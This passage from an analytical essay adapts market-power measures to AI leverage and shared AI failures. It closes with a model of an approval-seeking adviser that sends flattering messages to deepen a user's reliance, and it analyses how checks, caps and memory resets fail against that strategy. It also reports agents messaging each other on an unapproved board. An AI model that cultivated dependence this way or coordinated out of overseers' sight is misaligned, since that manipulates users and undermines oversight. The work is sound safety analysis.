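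The study can't show whether reliance is growing, either. Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and found that reliance and the other risk factors they tracked, taken together, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the people who send ratings may have changed over that time, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The study also treats every conversation separately, so the same person could account for many of the severe cases, and the researchers couldn't follow users who said they needed Claude to see what happened when they had to do without it.

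## Market-power measures as templates for measuring AI leverage

Customers have rarely gone without an AI long enough to show what they would lose. Economists have the same difficulty with ordinary suppliers, so they estimate a seller's *market power*, its ability to keep prices above the competitive level, from the prices, sales and capacities that companies already record. Like leverage, market power comes largely from buyers' lack of substitutes, so these methods could be templates for measuring an AI's leverage.

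### Prices and market shares

The *Lerner index* is the part of a price that the seller couldn't charge under competition, as a fraction of the whole price. Energy Exemplar, a supplier of energy-market software, writes it as:

(P − C)/P

Here P is the actual price and C is an estimate of the competitive price, usually the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose the town pays the waterworks operator 4 a week for water that costs 1 to supply, and that the town's gain of 10 is what remains after it pays. The index is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, and closing the manual plant doesn't change it until the operator raises the price. The operator could charge up to 5 before the closure and up to 14 after it, which would give indexes of 0.80 and 0.93. The Lerner index therefore measures power a seller is already using, whereas leverage is power it could use. For an AI company, P would be the price of a million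 tokens and C the cost of computing them, which outsiders have to guess.

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is calculated from market shares alone, by squaring each share in percentage points and adding the results. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny sellers scores close to 0. A market of three AI companies with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

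In a standard model where companies compete by choosing how much to produce, the average Lerner index equals the HHI, as a fraction of 10,000, divided by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The formula fails if buyers can hardly cut back. Ten equal sellers have an HHI of 1,000, or 0.1 as a fraction, so with an elasticity of 0.05 the formula gives an average Lerner index of 2, but the index can't exceed 1. *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets* (Newbery 2008) finds that the HHI gives implausible results for electricity unless it is adapted to allow for contracts. An AI that controls a hospital's ventilators would probably raise the same problem, since the hospital couldn't briefly use it less when the price rose.

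### Where buyers would go

To calculate a market share, regulators must first decide which products belong to the market. They often use the *hypothetical-monopolist test*. They begin with a narrow group of products and ask whether a single owner of all of them could profitably raise prices by a small but significant amount, usually 5% for a year. If too many buyers would switch to a product outside the group for the increase to be profitable, the regulators add that product and repeat the test.

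The test requires data on prices, profit margins and how many buyers would leave if prices rose. If the margin is m and the price rises by a fraction t, the owner breaks even when it loses t/(t + m) of its sales. Suppose one company owned every AI coding assistant and had a margin of 45%. It would break even on a 5% price rise if it lost 0.05/0.50 = 10% of its sales. If 15% of its customers would move to general chatbots, the price rise would be unprofitable, and the market has to include general chatbots. If only 4% would move, coding assistants are a market of their own, however many other AI products there are.

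The test's result depends on the current price. If the waterworks operator already charged 14, any further rise would send the town to bottled water, and the test would wrongly count bottled water as a good substitute. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1950s US court case about the company that made cellophane. An AI company that had already used all its leverage could appear harmless for the same reason.

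A *diversion ratio* describes where buyers go when they leave:

Diversion from A to B = buyers who switch from A to B / all buyers who leave A

Suppose 1,000 people give up chatbot A. If 600 move to chatbot B, 250 move to C and 150 go back to doing the work themselves, the ratios are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Getting these numbers requires observing or surveying people who leave. The ratios measure where people would go but not how much worse off they would be there. If the waterworks AI stopped, the whole town would turn to the manual plant whether the plant's water was worth 9 or only 2.

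In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for evidence of substitution in the daily use of 249 models between January and April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps reach many companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta didn't visibly change. Fradkin interprets this to mean that the Sonnet models were substitutes for each other but not for other companies' models. If so, Sonnet customers would have been more exposed than a count of rival models suggests, because Anthropic could withdraw both Sonnet models.

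The release of a new model is only indirect evidence of what would happen if it were withdrawn, because customers might not go back to the competitors they came from. OpenRouter's traffic also comes disproportionately from programming and role-playing apps, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly.

Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, a practice called *multihoming*. An app that already uses two suppliers may be able to move all its work to either one, which would give each supplier less leverage over it. But Fradkin suggests that apps mix models because different models are good at different jobs. In that case neither supplier could replace the other, and each would have more leverage. Usage figures are consistent with both explanations.

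### Whether the other suppliers could meet demand

A power station can have market power with a modest share of the market if the other stations can't meet demand without it. Regulators call such a supplier *pivotal*. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, a presentation from the organisation that runs California's grid, describes a measure of how close a supplier is to being pivotal:

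Residual supply index = (total supply − this supplier's uncommitted supply) / total demand

Below 1, the others can't meet demand without this supplier. Regulators need to know everyone's capacity and the demand in each hour.

Suppose three companies run AI models for a region's hospitals. They have computing capacity for 50, 30 and 20 million requests a day, and the hospitals need 75 million.

| Company's capacity | Capacity of the others | Residual supply index | Requests left unanswered if it stopped |
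|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 50 million | 0.67 | 25 million |
| 30 million | 70 million | 0.93 | 5 million |
| 20 million | 80 million | 1.07 | 0 |

The hospitals can't do without either of the two largest companies, but the HHI, again 3,800 when measured by capacity, would suggest that they need to worry mainly about the largest. The HHI also leaves out demand. If the hospitals needed only 45 million requests, the three companies' residual supply indices would be 1.11, 1.56 and 1.78, and the hospitals could lose any one company and still meet their needs. Ten equal companies with a total capacity of 100 million have an HHI of only 1,000, but if the hospitals needed 95 million requests, each company would have a residual supply index of 0.95, and the hospitals could spare none of them.

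AI providers face capacity limits because each answer takes computing time on scarce chips. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes these limits in a model of the market for large AI models, where they keep prices above cost even under intense price competition. A hospital that lost its AI supplier might find several good rivals, none with the spare capacity to serve it.

Sheffrin subtracts from a company's capacity any supply it has already promised to customers at fixed prices, since the company has nothing to gain by withholding it. If the largest AI company had committed 30 of its 50 million requests in this way, its index would rise from 0.67 to (100 − 20)/75 = 1.07. However, such a contract is much better at restraining a company that wants a higher price than an AI that breaks the contract by stopping work.

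The index was below 1 at California's peak hour in 2000 (0.86), 2001 (0.96) and 2002 (0.94). Sheffrin also found that it correlated significantly with the Lerner index during summer peak hours in 2000, the year of the state's electricity crisis. A supplier that is almost pivotal can have market power too, and suppliers may collude, so Sheffrin proposed that the index should be above 1.10 in at least 95% of hours. In the hospital example, even the smallest company would fail this test if every day were like the one in the table. In Sheffrin's illustration, five Californian suppliers were below 1.10 in 20 to 23% of hours in 2000. Extra capacity equal to a tenth of peak demand would have cut this to between 4 and 6%, and two of the five would have passed. Spare capacity anywhere in the market should also reduce the leverage of AI companies, because it makes each of them easier to replace.

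Economists disagree about how well the residual supply index works. Newbery finds it most useful when there is one dominant supplier or, with an extension, several similar ones. Arnedillo (2011), in *What Does the Evidence Really Say about the Residual Supply Index?*, argues that its apparent ability to predict prices may have come from errors in analysis and modelling. Sheffrin acknowledges that the index ignores congestion inside the grid, which can keep spare power in one place from reaching customers in another. The index would have a similar problem with an AI customer whose records only one supplier's system can read, because it would count rival capacity that the customer can't use.

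### What buyers would pay to keep a supplier

Many Americans have health insurance that covers treatment only at a network of hospitals. The insurer negotiates prices with each hospital, and a hospital that members would badly miss can ask for more. Capps, Dranove and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Competition and market power in option demand markets*, worked out how to estimate what members would pay to keep a hospital in the network, which is a withdrawal loss measured in money.

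People choose health insurance before they know what illness they will have, so the value they place on access to a hospital depends on how likely they are to need it. Capps and colleagues imagine a healthy young man who would pay $60,000 for access to a distant hospital if he needed a heart transplant, but only $10 if he tore a knee ligament. Since he will probably need neither, access might be worth only $5 to him at the start of the year. An organisation that relies on an AI model for rare emergencies would likewise have to weight what it would lose without the model by the probability of needing it.

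The calculation then has three steps.

1. Each hospital has a predictable value u to a given patient, which depends on such things as travel time and the patient's illness. A random personal preference is added to it.
2. Under the usual assumption about the random part, known as the *logit model*, the patient chooses hospital j with probability sⱼ = exp(uⱼ)/(sum of exp(u) over all hospitals). The expected value of the patient's best choice is the natural logarithm of that sum.
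3. Removing hospital j multiplies the sum by 1 − sⱼ, so the patient's expected loss is:

ln[1/(1 − sⱼ)]

The loss is 0.11 if the hospital has a tenth of the patients, 0.69 if it has half, 2.30 if it has nine tenths and 4.61 if it has 99%. When a supplier's share rises from half the market to nine tenths, the share less than doubles, but buyers' potential loss more than triples.

The loss also depends on who the customers are. Suppose chatbot X serves half of every group of users, so that users would lose 0.69 on average without it. Chatbot Y also serves half of all users, but it has 99% of one group, such as people who speak a language that the others handle badly, and 1% of an equally large second group. Without Y, users would lose (4.61 + 0.01)/2 = 2.31 on average, more than three times as much as without X, even though the two chatbots have the same market share.

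Capps and colleagues estimated the choice model from 41,083 patients admitted to 22 hospitals in San Diego in 1991. They compared each private hospital's profits with what patients would lose without it, and found a correlation between 0.75 and 0.90 in four versions of the analysis. In one version, each extra unit of patient loss was associated with $2,233 more profit from managed-care patients. At that rate, one successful hospital would earn about $4.1 million more than a less successful one.

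This is some of the best evidence that a supplier's gains follow from what buyers would lose without it, as Emerson's equation implies. But the sample had only 17 private hospitals in one city, and both the loss and the profit are totals over patients. A big hospital would have large totals for both even if individual patients did not especially depend on it, so part of the correlation may reflect size alone.

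### The six measures at the waterworks

The table applies each measure to the closure of the manual plant, which could supply the whole town on its own. The operator charges 4 a week throughout.

| Measure | Manual plant open | Manual plant closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lerner index | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| HHI, by water sold | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Could the operator profitably raise its price by 5%? | Yes | Yes |
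| Diversion ratio from the AI to the manual plant | 1 | 0 |
| Residual supply index of the AI | 1 | 0 |
| Most the town would pay, above the current price, to keep the AI | 1 | 10 |

The AI sells all the water while the manual plant stands idle, so the HHI doesn't change. If it were based on capacity instead of sales, it would rise from 5,000 to 10,000. The 5% test has the same result both times because a price rise of 0.2 isn't enough to make the town switch even when it can.

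The diversion ratio and the residual supply index do change when the manual plant closes. Suppose instead that the plant stays open but its operators lose their skills. They can still pump enough water, but at such expense that manual operation is worth only 2. Both measures remain at 1, although the town would now pay up to 8 to keep the AI. Of the six measures, only willingness to pay reflects how bad the alternative is.

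The town's choices wouldn't reveal this figure, however. The town buys all its water from the AI whether the manual plant's water is worth 9 or 2, and when the AI's share is 1, the logit formula gives an infinite loss. The formula works in San Diego because patients with similar needs make different choices. Wherever everyone uses the same AI, someone has to estimate the value of the alternative directly.

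### Where the analogy breaks

Sellers usually exploit market power by raising prices, whereas an AI or its operator might ask for favours instead. If the waterworks operator demanded a seat on the budget committee, the Lerner index would stay at 0.75. An economist could treat a favour that costs the town 6 a week as a price rise from 4 to 10, raising the index to 0.90. But companies don't record favours in their accounts, and a favour may be worth less to the operator than it costs the town. Capps and colleagues assume that every hospital captures the same fraction of the available gain, and they were able to use profits to estimate how buyers' losses translate into suppliers' income. Nobody has comparable data on what AI suppliers obtain through requests.

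Many people also use AI for free. With a price of zero the Lerner index has no value, and a 5% rise is no rise at all. The 2023 US guidelines partly deal with this by extending the hypothetical-monopolist test to worse terms of other kinds, as ProMarket explains. A regulator could ask whether the owner of all the free chatbots could show more advertisements or keep conversations for longer without losing too many users, but would have to decide what counts as a small worsening. (The test's place in those guidelines is itself in dispute. Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, argues that they may weaken enforcement against mergers by demoting it.)

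The logit measure works better for free services. The San Diego patients all had insurance and paid about the same at every hospital, so Capps and colleagues could estimate from their choices, without using prices, how much patients would lose if a hospital became unavailable. They needed profits only to convert those losses into dollars.

The formula's result depends on which options the modeller includes. Suppose 50% of the people in an office write their reports with one AI, 5% use another AI, and 45% write without any. Among AI users, the first AI has a share of 50/55, or 91%, which gives a loss of 2.40 for each of them. If writing unaided counts as an option, the share is 50% and the loss is 0.69 for each person in the office. The second calculation is the right one for leverage, because people can also write unaided. The hospital model didn't include staying at home as an option, since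 patients who did so weren't in the data, so it assumed every patient had to go to some hospital.

A market boundary can also separate services that should be measured together. *The price effects of cross-market mergers* criticises the standard methods for assuming that hospitals gain leverage from a merger only if they offer the same services to the same patients. Suppose one AI runs a town's water, payroll and bus timetable. If it stopped any one of these, the town's few engineers could take over and the town would lose 1 a week, but they could not take over all three at once. Measuring each market separately gives a total loss of 3 a week, but the town might lose 20 a week if the AI stopped everything.

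Finally, the analyst has to decide whether to count shares by company, model or owner. Suppose the three companies that serve the hospitals all run copies of the same model. The HHI is 3,800 by company and 10,000 by model. The company figure is relevant if a company might withhold its service, and the model figure if the model itself might refuse or fail, which would remove all three suppliers together. If instead the two larger companies had one owner, the HHI by owner would be 6,800 and the owner's residual supply index would be 20/75, or 0.27, even if the two companies' models had nothing in common. Competition law is directed at the owners. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta in its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI.

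### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track how AI shifts power among four groups: the technology sector, governments, universities and civil society. The paper cites the HHI as an example of how a simple index can influence policy, but its authors don't want to reduce power to a single number. Like Emerson, they treat power as a relation between two parties, and they would describe A's power over B by six quantities. At the waterworks, with the operator as A and the town as B, the six would be as follows.

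| Dimension | Meaning | Effect of closing the manual plant |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | The resources A can draw on | None |
| Means | The ways A can use them to influence B | None |
| Scope | The parts of B's behaviour that A can affect | Grows from one favour to ten |
| Degree | How far A can change the probability of each action | Rises for the nine favours the town used to refuse |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to influence B | None |
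| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply or, in another passage, to refuse | Depends on the definition |

Neither dependence nor the quality of B's alternatives is one of the six dimensions. Dependence could enter through the cost to B, but Kim and colleagues describe that cost in two ways. Their list of dimensions treats it as what B gives up by complying with A's demands, while their diagram treats it as what B would suffer by refusing. The closure raises the cost of refusing from 1 to 10 but doesn't change the cost of granting a particular favour. An index meant to reflect dependence should therefore use the cost of refusing, which is Harsanyi's *strength* of power.

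Scope and degree would also reflect the closure, but only if the people scoring the index knew how the town would respond to demands. Kim and colleagues' examples for the technology sector are mostly bases, such as money, data, computing power and capable models. An index built mainly from these would tend to miss customers' loss of other suppliers, as the option-based measures do.

The index is still only a concept and has no scores. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing its indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous expert surveys, known as the Delphi method, so the experts could still add one for how well each group would manage without another group. The index would not cover an AI system's own leverage, because Kim and colleagues chose to measure the groups that shape the algorithms rather than the algorithms themselves.

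## Dependence on one AI system and dependence on AI in general

If the town has three interchangeable AI-run plants and no manual plant, it loses nothing if only one of them stops. A regulator who calculated the withdrawal loss one system at a time would record 0 for each. Yet if all three stopped, the town would have no water and would lose 10 a week.

*Category dependence* is dependence on AI systems taken together. To measure it, we calculate the loss for a set of systems instead of a single one. Here the loss is 0 for any one or two systems and 10 for all three. Reopening the manual plant would cut the loss for all three to 1 and leave the other losses at 0, so a measure applied to one system at a time gives the same result whether or not the town has a fallback. Three systems make 7 such sets and ten make 1,023, but we only need to examine the sets that might stop together.

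### How much the suppliers could claim

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is one way to divide the 10 a week between the town and its three suppliers. The four arrive at an imaginary meeting one at a time, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to what those present can achieve together. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of arrival.

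Four participants can arrive in 24 orders. The group can produce water worth 10 once the town and at least one supplier have arrived, and further suppliers add nothing. So a supplier receives 10 only if it arrives second, right after the town, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Its Shapley value is 10 × 2/24, or about 0.83. The town receives 10 unless it arrives first, as it does in 6 orders, so its value is 10 × 18/24 = 7.5.

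If the three suppliers act as one, there are only two participants. Whichever arrives second receives 10, so each side gets 5. The AI side's share doubles from 2.5 to 5, although neither the plants nor the town's needs have changed.

| Arrangement | Town's share | AI side's share |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate suppliers | 7.5 | 2.5 (0.83 each) |
| Two act as one, the third stays separate | 6.67 | 3.33 (1.67 for the pair, 1.67 for the third) |
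| All three act as one | 5 | 5 |
| Three separate suppliers, manual plant open | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| All three act as one, manual plant open | 9.5 | 0.5 |

When only two of the three AI suppliers join forces, they get no more than they had separately, and the whole gain goes to the third. De Luca finds something similar in a game where four farm workers sell their labour to one landowner. If two of them form a union and hold back work, the wage rises, but only the two non-members benefit, and the members end up worse off. If all four join, the wage reaches its maximum. The manual plant weakens the case for a cartel of all three AI suppliers, because it reduces their gain from acting together from 2.5 a week to 0.25.

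The amounts are less reliable than their ranking. The undercutting in Mohseni's model would leave the town with all 10. The Shapley value gives the suppliers 2.5 between them because it includes the orders in which a supplier meets the town before any rival has arrived. That is reasonable if the town doesn't know which suppliers will be available when it needs them, but too generous to the suppliers if all three are always there. De Luca objects more broadly that methods of this kind can't represent a threat, because they only allow a player to be in a group or out of it.

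### What could stop every system at once

Dependence on AI in general gives someone leverage only if they can stop all the systems, or convince people that they will. AIs might be able to do this by coordinating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged large numbers of messages on an unapproved message board. The agents all worked for one company, so this is evidence that barriers between systems can fail, but not that rival companies' systems would collude.

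Copies of one model may not need to exchange messages to refuse together, since they would all refuse under the same conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything that relies on it. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from several companies doesn't help if they all build on the same model. It adds that the same error may have different effects at companies that train the model further on their own data, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee identical decisions.

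A shared model can also disappear for everyone at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this with a hurricane, which insurers can treat as an outside event of measurable strength. If a regulator pulled a model from the market, every company that had deployed it would be affected, and there would be no obvious way to measure the severity.

Rival AI companies may also share a supplier of computing power. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some of their users. According to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*, Anthropic reported errors at 6.23 Pacific time and a fix at 9.16, and Grok's maker reported a fix at 10.05. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from about 7.43 to 8.17.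 All three therefore had problems at the same time for about half an hour.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents computing power from the company but hadn't said whether its own trouble was connected, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). If it was, a customer who kept Claude as a backup for Grok was relying on two services that could fail together.

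The owner of such a data centre would also have leverage over a rival that rents it. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), which SpaceX would presumably lose if it cut Anthropic off. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it could probably keep part of its service running.

ITPro also mentions the possibility that users of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't support this, but customers switching from other systems could overload a supplier with little spare capacity.

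Customers with more than one supplier still had problems that morning. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a status page for its computer services, reported trouble with OpenAI and then with Claude. Cursor blamed its disruption on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

### Faults that separately trained models share

Different companies' models can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%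 for random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and size, so a customer who picks the two best models may get two that make many of the same mistakes.

They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, so applying to 20 employers did not give an applicant 20 separate chances. Shared mistakes aren't the only explanation, since 20 employers who ranked applicants perfectly would all interview the same quarter and turn away the other 75%.

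How surprising the agreement is depends on how often we expect independent models to agree. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of it depends on this choice of baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes. The one-third baseline assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, but students working separately often choose the same misleading option.

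The baseline matters even more for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Error here means the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who gave every event a 30% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

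A shared fault that nobody controls gives nobody leverage, even if it stops all three plants and the town loses 10 a week. But someone who discovered an input that stops all three could threaten the town as effectively as a cartel of the suppliers could.

### Whether competition is enough protection

One view is that competition among AI systems protects people, because no system can extract favours by withholding service while others are willing to provide it. This is Mohseni's result applied to AI, and some evidence supports it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists dependence on a few model providers as a single point of failure, but says that providers run several families of models that fail in different ways and that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that users turned to Claude,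 Gemini and Copilot during one ChatGPT outage, but gives no figures.

On the other view, all of this is true, but society could still become unable to do without AI. Each system could be replaced by another, so no single one would have power, but people would have lost the ability to go back. Emerson's equation requires a party A on whom B depends, and "AI in general" is not a party that could make a demand. People would still depend on AI, and would lose 10 if all the systems went, but nobody would hold the matching power or be able to give it up.

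*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a practice that looks efficient in one firm can make a whole society fragile when it is widely repeated. Suppose upkeep of the manual plant costs the town 0.5 a week, or 26 a year. The town estimates a 3% chance each year of losing all AI-run water for good, and could rebuild a closed plant in 30 weeks by hiring operators from other towns. Keeping the plant would then save it 9 a week for 30 weeks, or 270, with a 3% probability, which is worth about 8 a year. The town closes the plant, and so does every other town that makes the same calculation. With no operators left to hire, rebuilding takes 150 weeks, so the expected loss is 3% of 1,350, or about 40 a year. This exceeds the 26 saved on upkeep, so each town is worse off than if they had all kept their plants, although none of them made an error when it decided.

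*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in which a shared algorithm looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would.

It is much less certain how hard the loss would be to reverse. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from any real society, and old textbooks and newly trained teachers might speed recovery. In the self-published theory *Power as Relative Position*, Diau claims that when one member of a system disappears, others' dependence shifts to the members that remain and the imbalance survives. This fits the loss of one AI supplier, but the claim relies on a result about removing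 members of a network at random, which doesn't cover a fault that removes all the AI suppliers together.

"Nobody can reverse it" is also too strong if governments can act. A single company can't see the problem by checking its own backup plan, which may be sound. Suppose ten banks use ten different AI providers and all name an eleventh as their backup, which has room for two of them. If a data centre shared by five of the providers fails, three banks get nothing. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) therefore calls for substitutes to be assessed across a whole sector as well as firm by firm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that regulators supervise the shared provider directly and limit how much institutions rely on it. In July 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicted that the UK would designate major AI providers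 as "critical third parties" to the financial sector by the end of the year. These measures would make the shared providers safer, but a town whose operators have all retired would still need AI.

### Data that would separate the two views

The two views can both be true, because one is about whether anybody can withhold AI and the other is about whether people could manage without it. Records of correlated failures are a test of the first. If three services were each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year, so half an hour together, as on 3 September, would be more than fifty years' worth. This is weak evidence, since the 1% is invented, the outages were partial, and the day attracted attention because it was unusual. Several years of outage logs from every major provider, with causes, would give a reliable rate of simultaneous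 failure.

Outage logs would miss cases where models stay online but make the same mistake. To test for these, *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* proposes replacing a shared model with a separately trained one while keeping everything else fixed, including the customers' data and the later steps of the calculation. The change in the results would show how much the customers' errors depend on the shared model.

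Time to switch also matters to the first view, since rival suppliers are no help until the town can connect to them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) suggests converting every model's output into one common format, so that the software that uses it doesn't have to change when the model does. It also distinguishes between substituting another model when one is unavailable and running in a reduced mode. Switching time needs to be measured for both, because a hospital might move from one AI to another in ten minutes but take three months to go back to paper.

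The second view depends on how much people can do without any AI. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills", in which people practise doing the work themselves. A useful drill has to switch off every AI system at once, because one that only moved work from one AI provider to another would always show a loss of 0, whether or not anyone could still run the manual plant. The loss from a full drill is largest where the drill is most needed. In a week's drill, the town would lose 1 if its manual plant were still in good order and 10 if it weren't.

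## Why an optimising system might make people depend on it

At the waterworks, the AI has mostly gained leverage without trying to, because the council closed the manual plant, the operators forgot their skills, or the town grew. But an AI that optimises a reward might have a reason to cause such changes, just as it might have a reason to acquire money or equipment.

### Building dependence or acquiring options

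Suppose cheap electricity is worth 1 a week to the AI, which discounts the future by 1% a week. It could buy solar panels that would supply it from next week onwards, which would be worth 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 99. Or it could get the town to close the manual plant and then demand the electricity as a favour. But the demand would alarm the council, which could rebuild the plant in 30 weeks. The AI would get the electricity only for those 30 weeks, so the favour would be worth about 26.

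On these numbers, the AI should buy the panels unless they cost at least 73 more than getting the plant closed. The difference might well be that large, because panels require money, land and permission, whereas the council may close the plant simply because the AI works well.

When the town responds to demands, as it does here, dependence is another way to acquire options, and an AI that seeks options for the reasons given in the power-seeking theorem would choose whichever way took fewer resources. But in practice, an audit of the AI's purchases would reveal the panels but not the closure. The gain from dependence also lasts only until people find an alternative, and a demand gives them a reason to look for one.

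If an AI's reward rose with people's reliance on it, it could benefit from that reliance without making any demands. The reward might be based on users' approval or the hours they spend with the system. Without such demands, the town would have no reason to rebuild its plant.

### An adviser that earns approval

Oberman works out when an adviser benefits from building reliance in this way. His adviser can only send messages, so all it can accumulate is influence over the person who reads them. He calls this the adviser's "analogue of resource acquisition".

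In each round, the adviser either *answers*, which means giving the most helpful reply it can, or *cultivates*, which means sending a slightly less useful message that makes the person rely on it more, such as flattery. The model uses six quantities:

- ε is the person's reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice.
- η is the share of her remaining independence that one cultivating message removes.
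- δ is the share of her reliance that fades each round.
- c is the approval that the adviser gives up by cultivating instead of answering.
- α is the extra approval that the adviser would earn each round if she relied on it completely.
- γ is the adviser's patience, the discount factor it applies to each later round.

After a cultivating message, her reliance in the next round is:

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

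The adviser's reward in each round is her approval of the message itself plus αε. The αε term reflects an assumption that someone who already defers to the adviser questions the same answer less and rates it higher.

Take a person who doesn't yet rely on the adviser at all. One cultivating message costs c now and raises her reliance by η. This adds αη to the next round's approval, αη(1 − δ) to the approval in the round after that, and so on. With discounting, the additions sum to αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). Cultivating pays when this sum exceeds c, which is the same as:

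γ > c/(αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's example, c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the patience threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At a patience of 0.9, a cultivating message returns 0.09, which is less than c, so the adviser always answers. At 0.95 the message returns 0.19, so the adviser cultivates.

The returns from cultivating her reliance shrink as she has less independence left to lose. At a patience of 0.95, the adviser cultivates for 64 rounds, which brings her reliance to 47%, and only answers from then on. At 0.99, it cultivates for 229 rounds and her reliance reaches 90%. If the adviser always recommends the easy task over the worthwhile one, as in the earlier example, a person with 47% reliance does the worthwhile task in 53% of rounds.

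The result is sensitive to how fast reliance fades. If 5% of it faded each round, the threshold would rise to 0.952, and the adviser with a patience of 0.95 would never cultivate reliance. If 10% faded, the threshold would be 1, so no adviser that discounted the future at all would cultivate it.

### What a check, a cap and a reset achieve

A safeguard that limits how much any single message can change what a person does can miss growth in her reliance, because a message can tell her to do exactly what she had already planned and still make her more likely to follow the next one. If she follows 1% of the advice, no message can change more than 1% of her behaviour, and if she follows 47%, a message can change up to 47%. A check that compares each message with her current reliance therefore passes every message. A fixed limit, such as 5%, would eventually block harmful recommendations, but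 it would still miss the growth in reliance.

Testing her reliance once, before launch, doesn't solve this either. Oberman proves that the reliance measured at launch, on its own, sets no limit on the eventual loss short of losing everything. Two advisers could pass the same test, and the more patient one could later build far more reliance.

A *cap* keeps reliance below a set level, whatever happens in the conversation. In the example, a cap of 10% would limit her loss to a tenth of the value of each round. The adviser would still have a reason to cultivate reliance up to the cap, and a cap doesn't reverse the effects of advice she has already taken. Suppose a council follows 5% of an adviser's recommendations, and the adviser recommends selling the manual plant every week. After 60 weeks, there is a 95% chance that the council has sold it. A cap also blocks good advice as well as bad, and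 somebody has to enforce it. Oberman notes that the people in the institutions that would enforce it use AI themselves.

A *reset* wipes the adviser's memory after a fixed number of rounds, and in the model it also returns the person's reliance to its starting level. With a patience of 0.95 and sessions of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round can benefit the adviser in the 14 later rounds. The total benefit is 0.097, just under the message's cost of 0.1. With 16 rounds, it is 0.102. The adviser's best policy is therefore never to cultivate in 15-round sessions but to cultivate in 16-round ones. This abrupt change in policy has a tiny effect, because in 16 rounds the adviser cultivates only once and raises reliance to 1%. In a session of 100 rounds, it would cultivate 54 times and raise reliance to 42%.

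A reset discourages the system from cultivating reliance by leaving it too little time to benefit, so it fails if reliance grows quickly. If each cultivating message removed 20% of the person's remaining independence, the system would make up in the next round for what it gave up by sending the first one, and 14 of them could bring the person's reliance to 96%. A reset also doesn't help someone who trusts the adviser heavily from the start of every session.

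The model leaves out several things that could change these results. Reliance grows only through cultivation, regardless of how good the advice is, whereas people often rely on an assistant because it is usually right. The person can only follow a message or ignore it, so she can't infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose another route herself. Her goals never change, her skills never fade, and she has no second adviser to consult. The lack of a second adviser probably matters most for products on sale, since a competitor that answered without cultivating reliance would be slightly more useful in every round.

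### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

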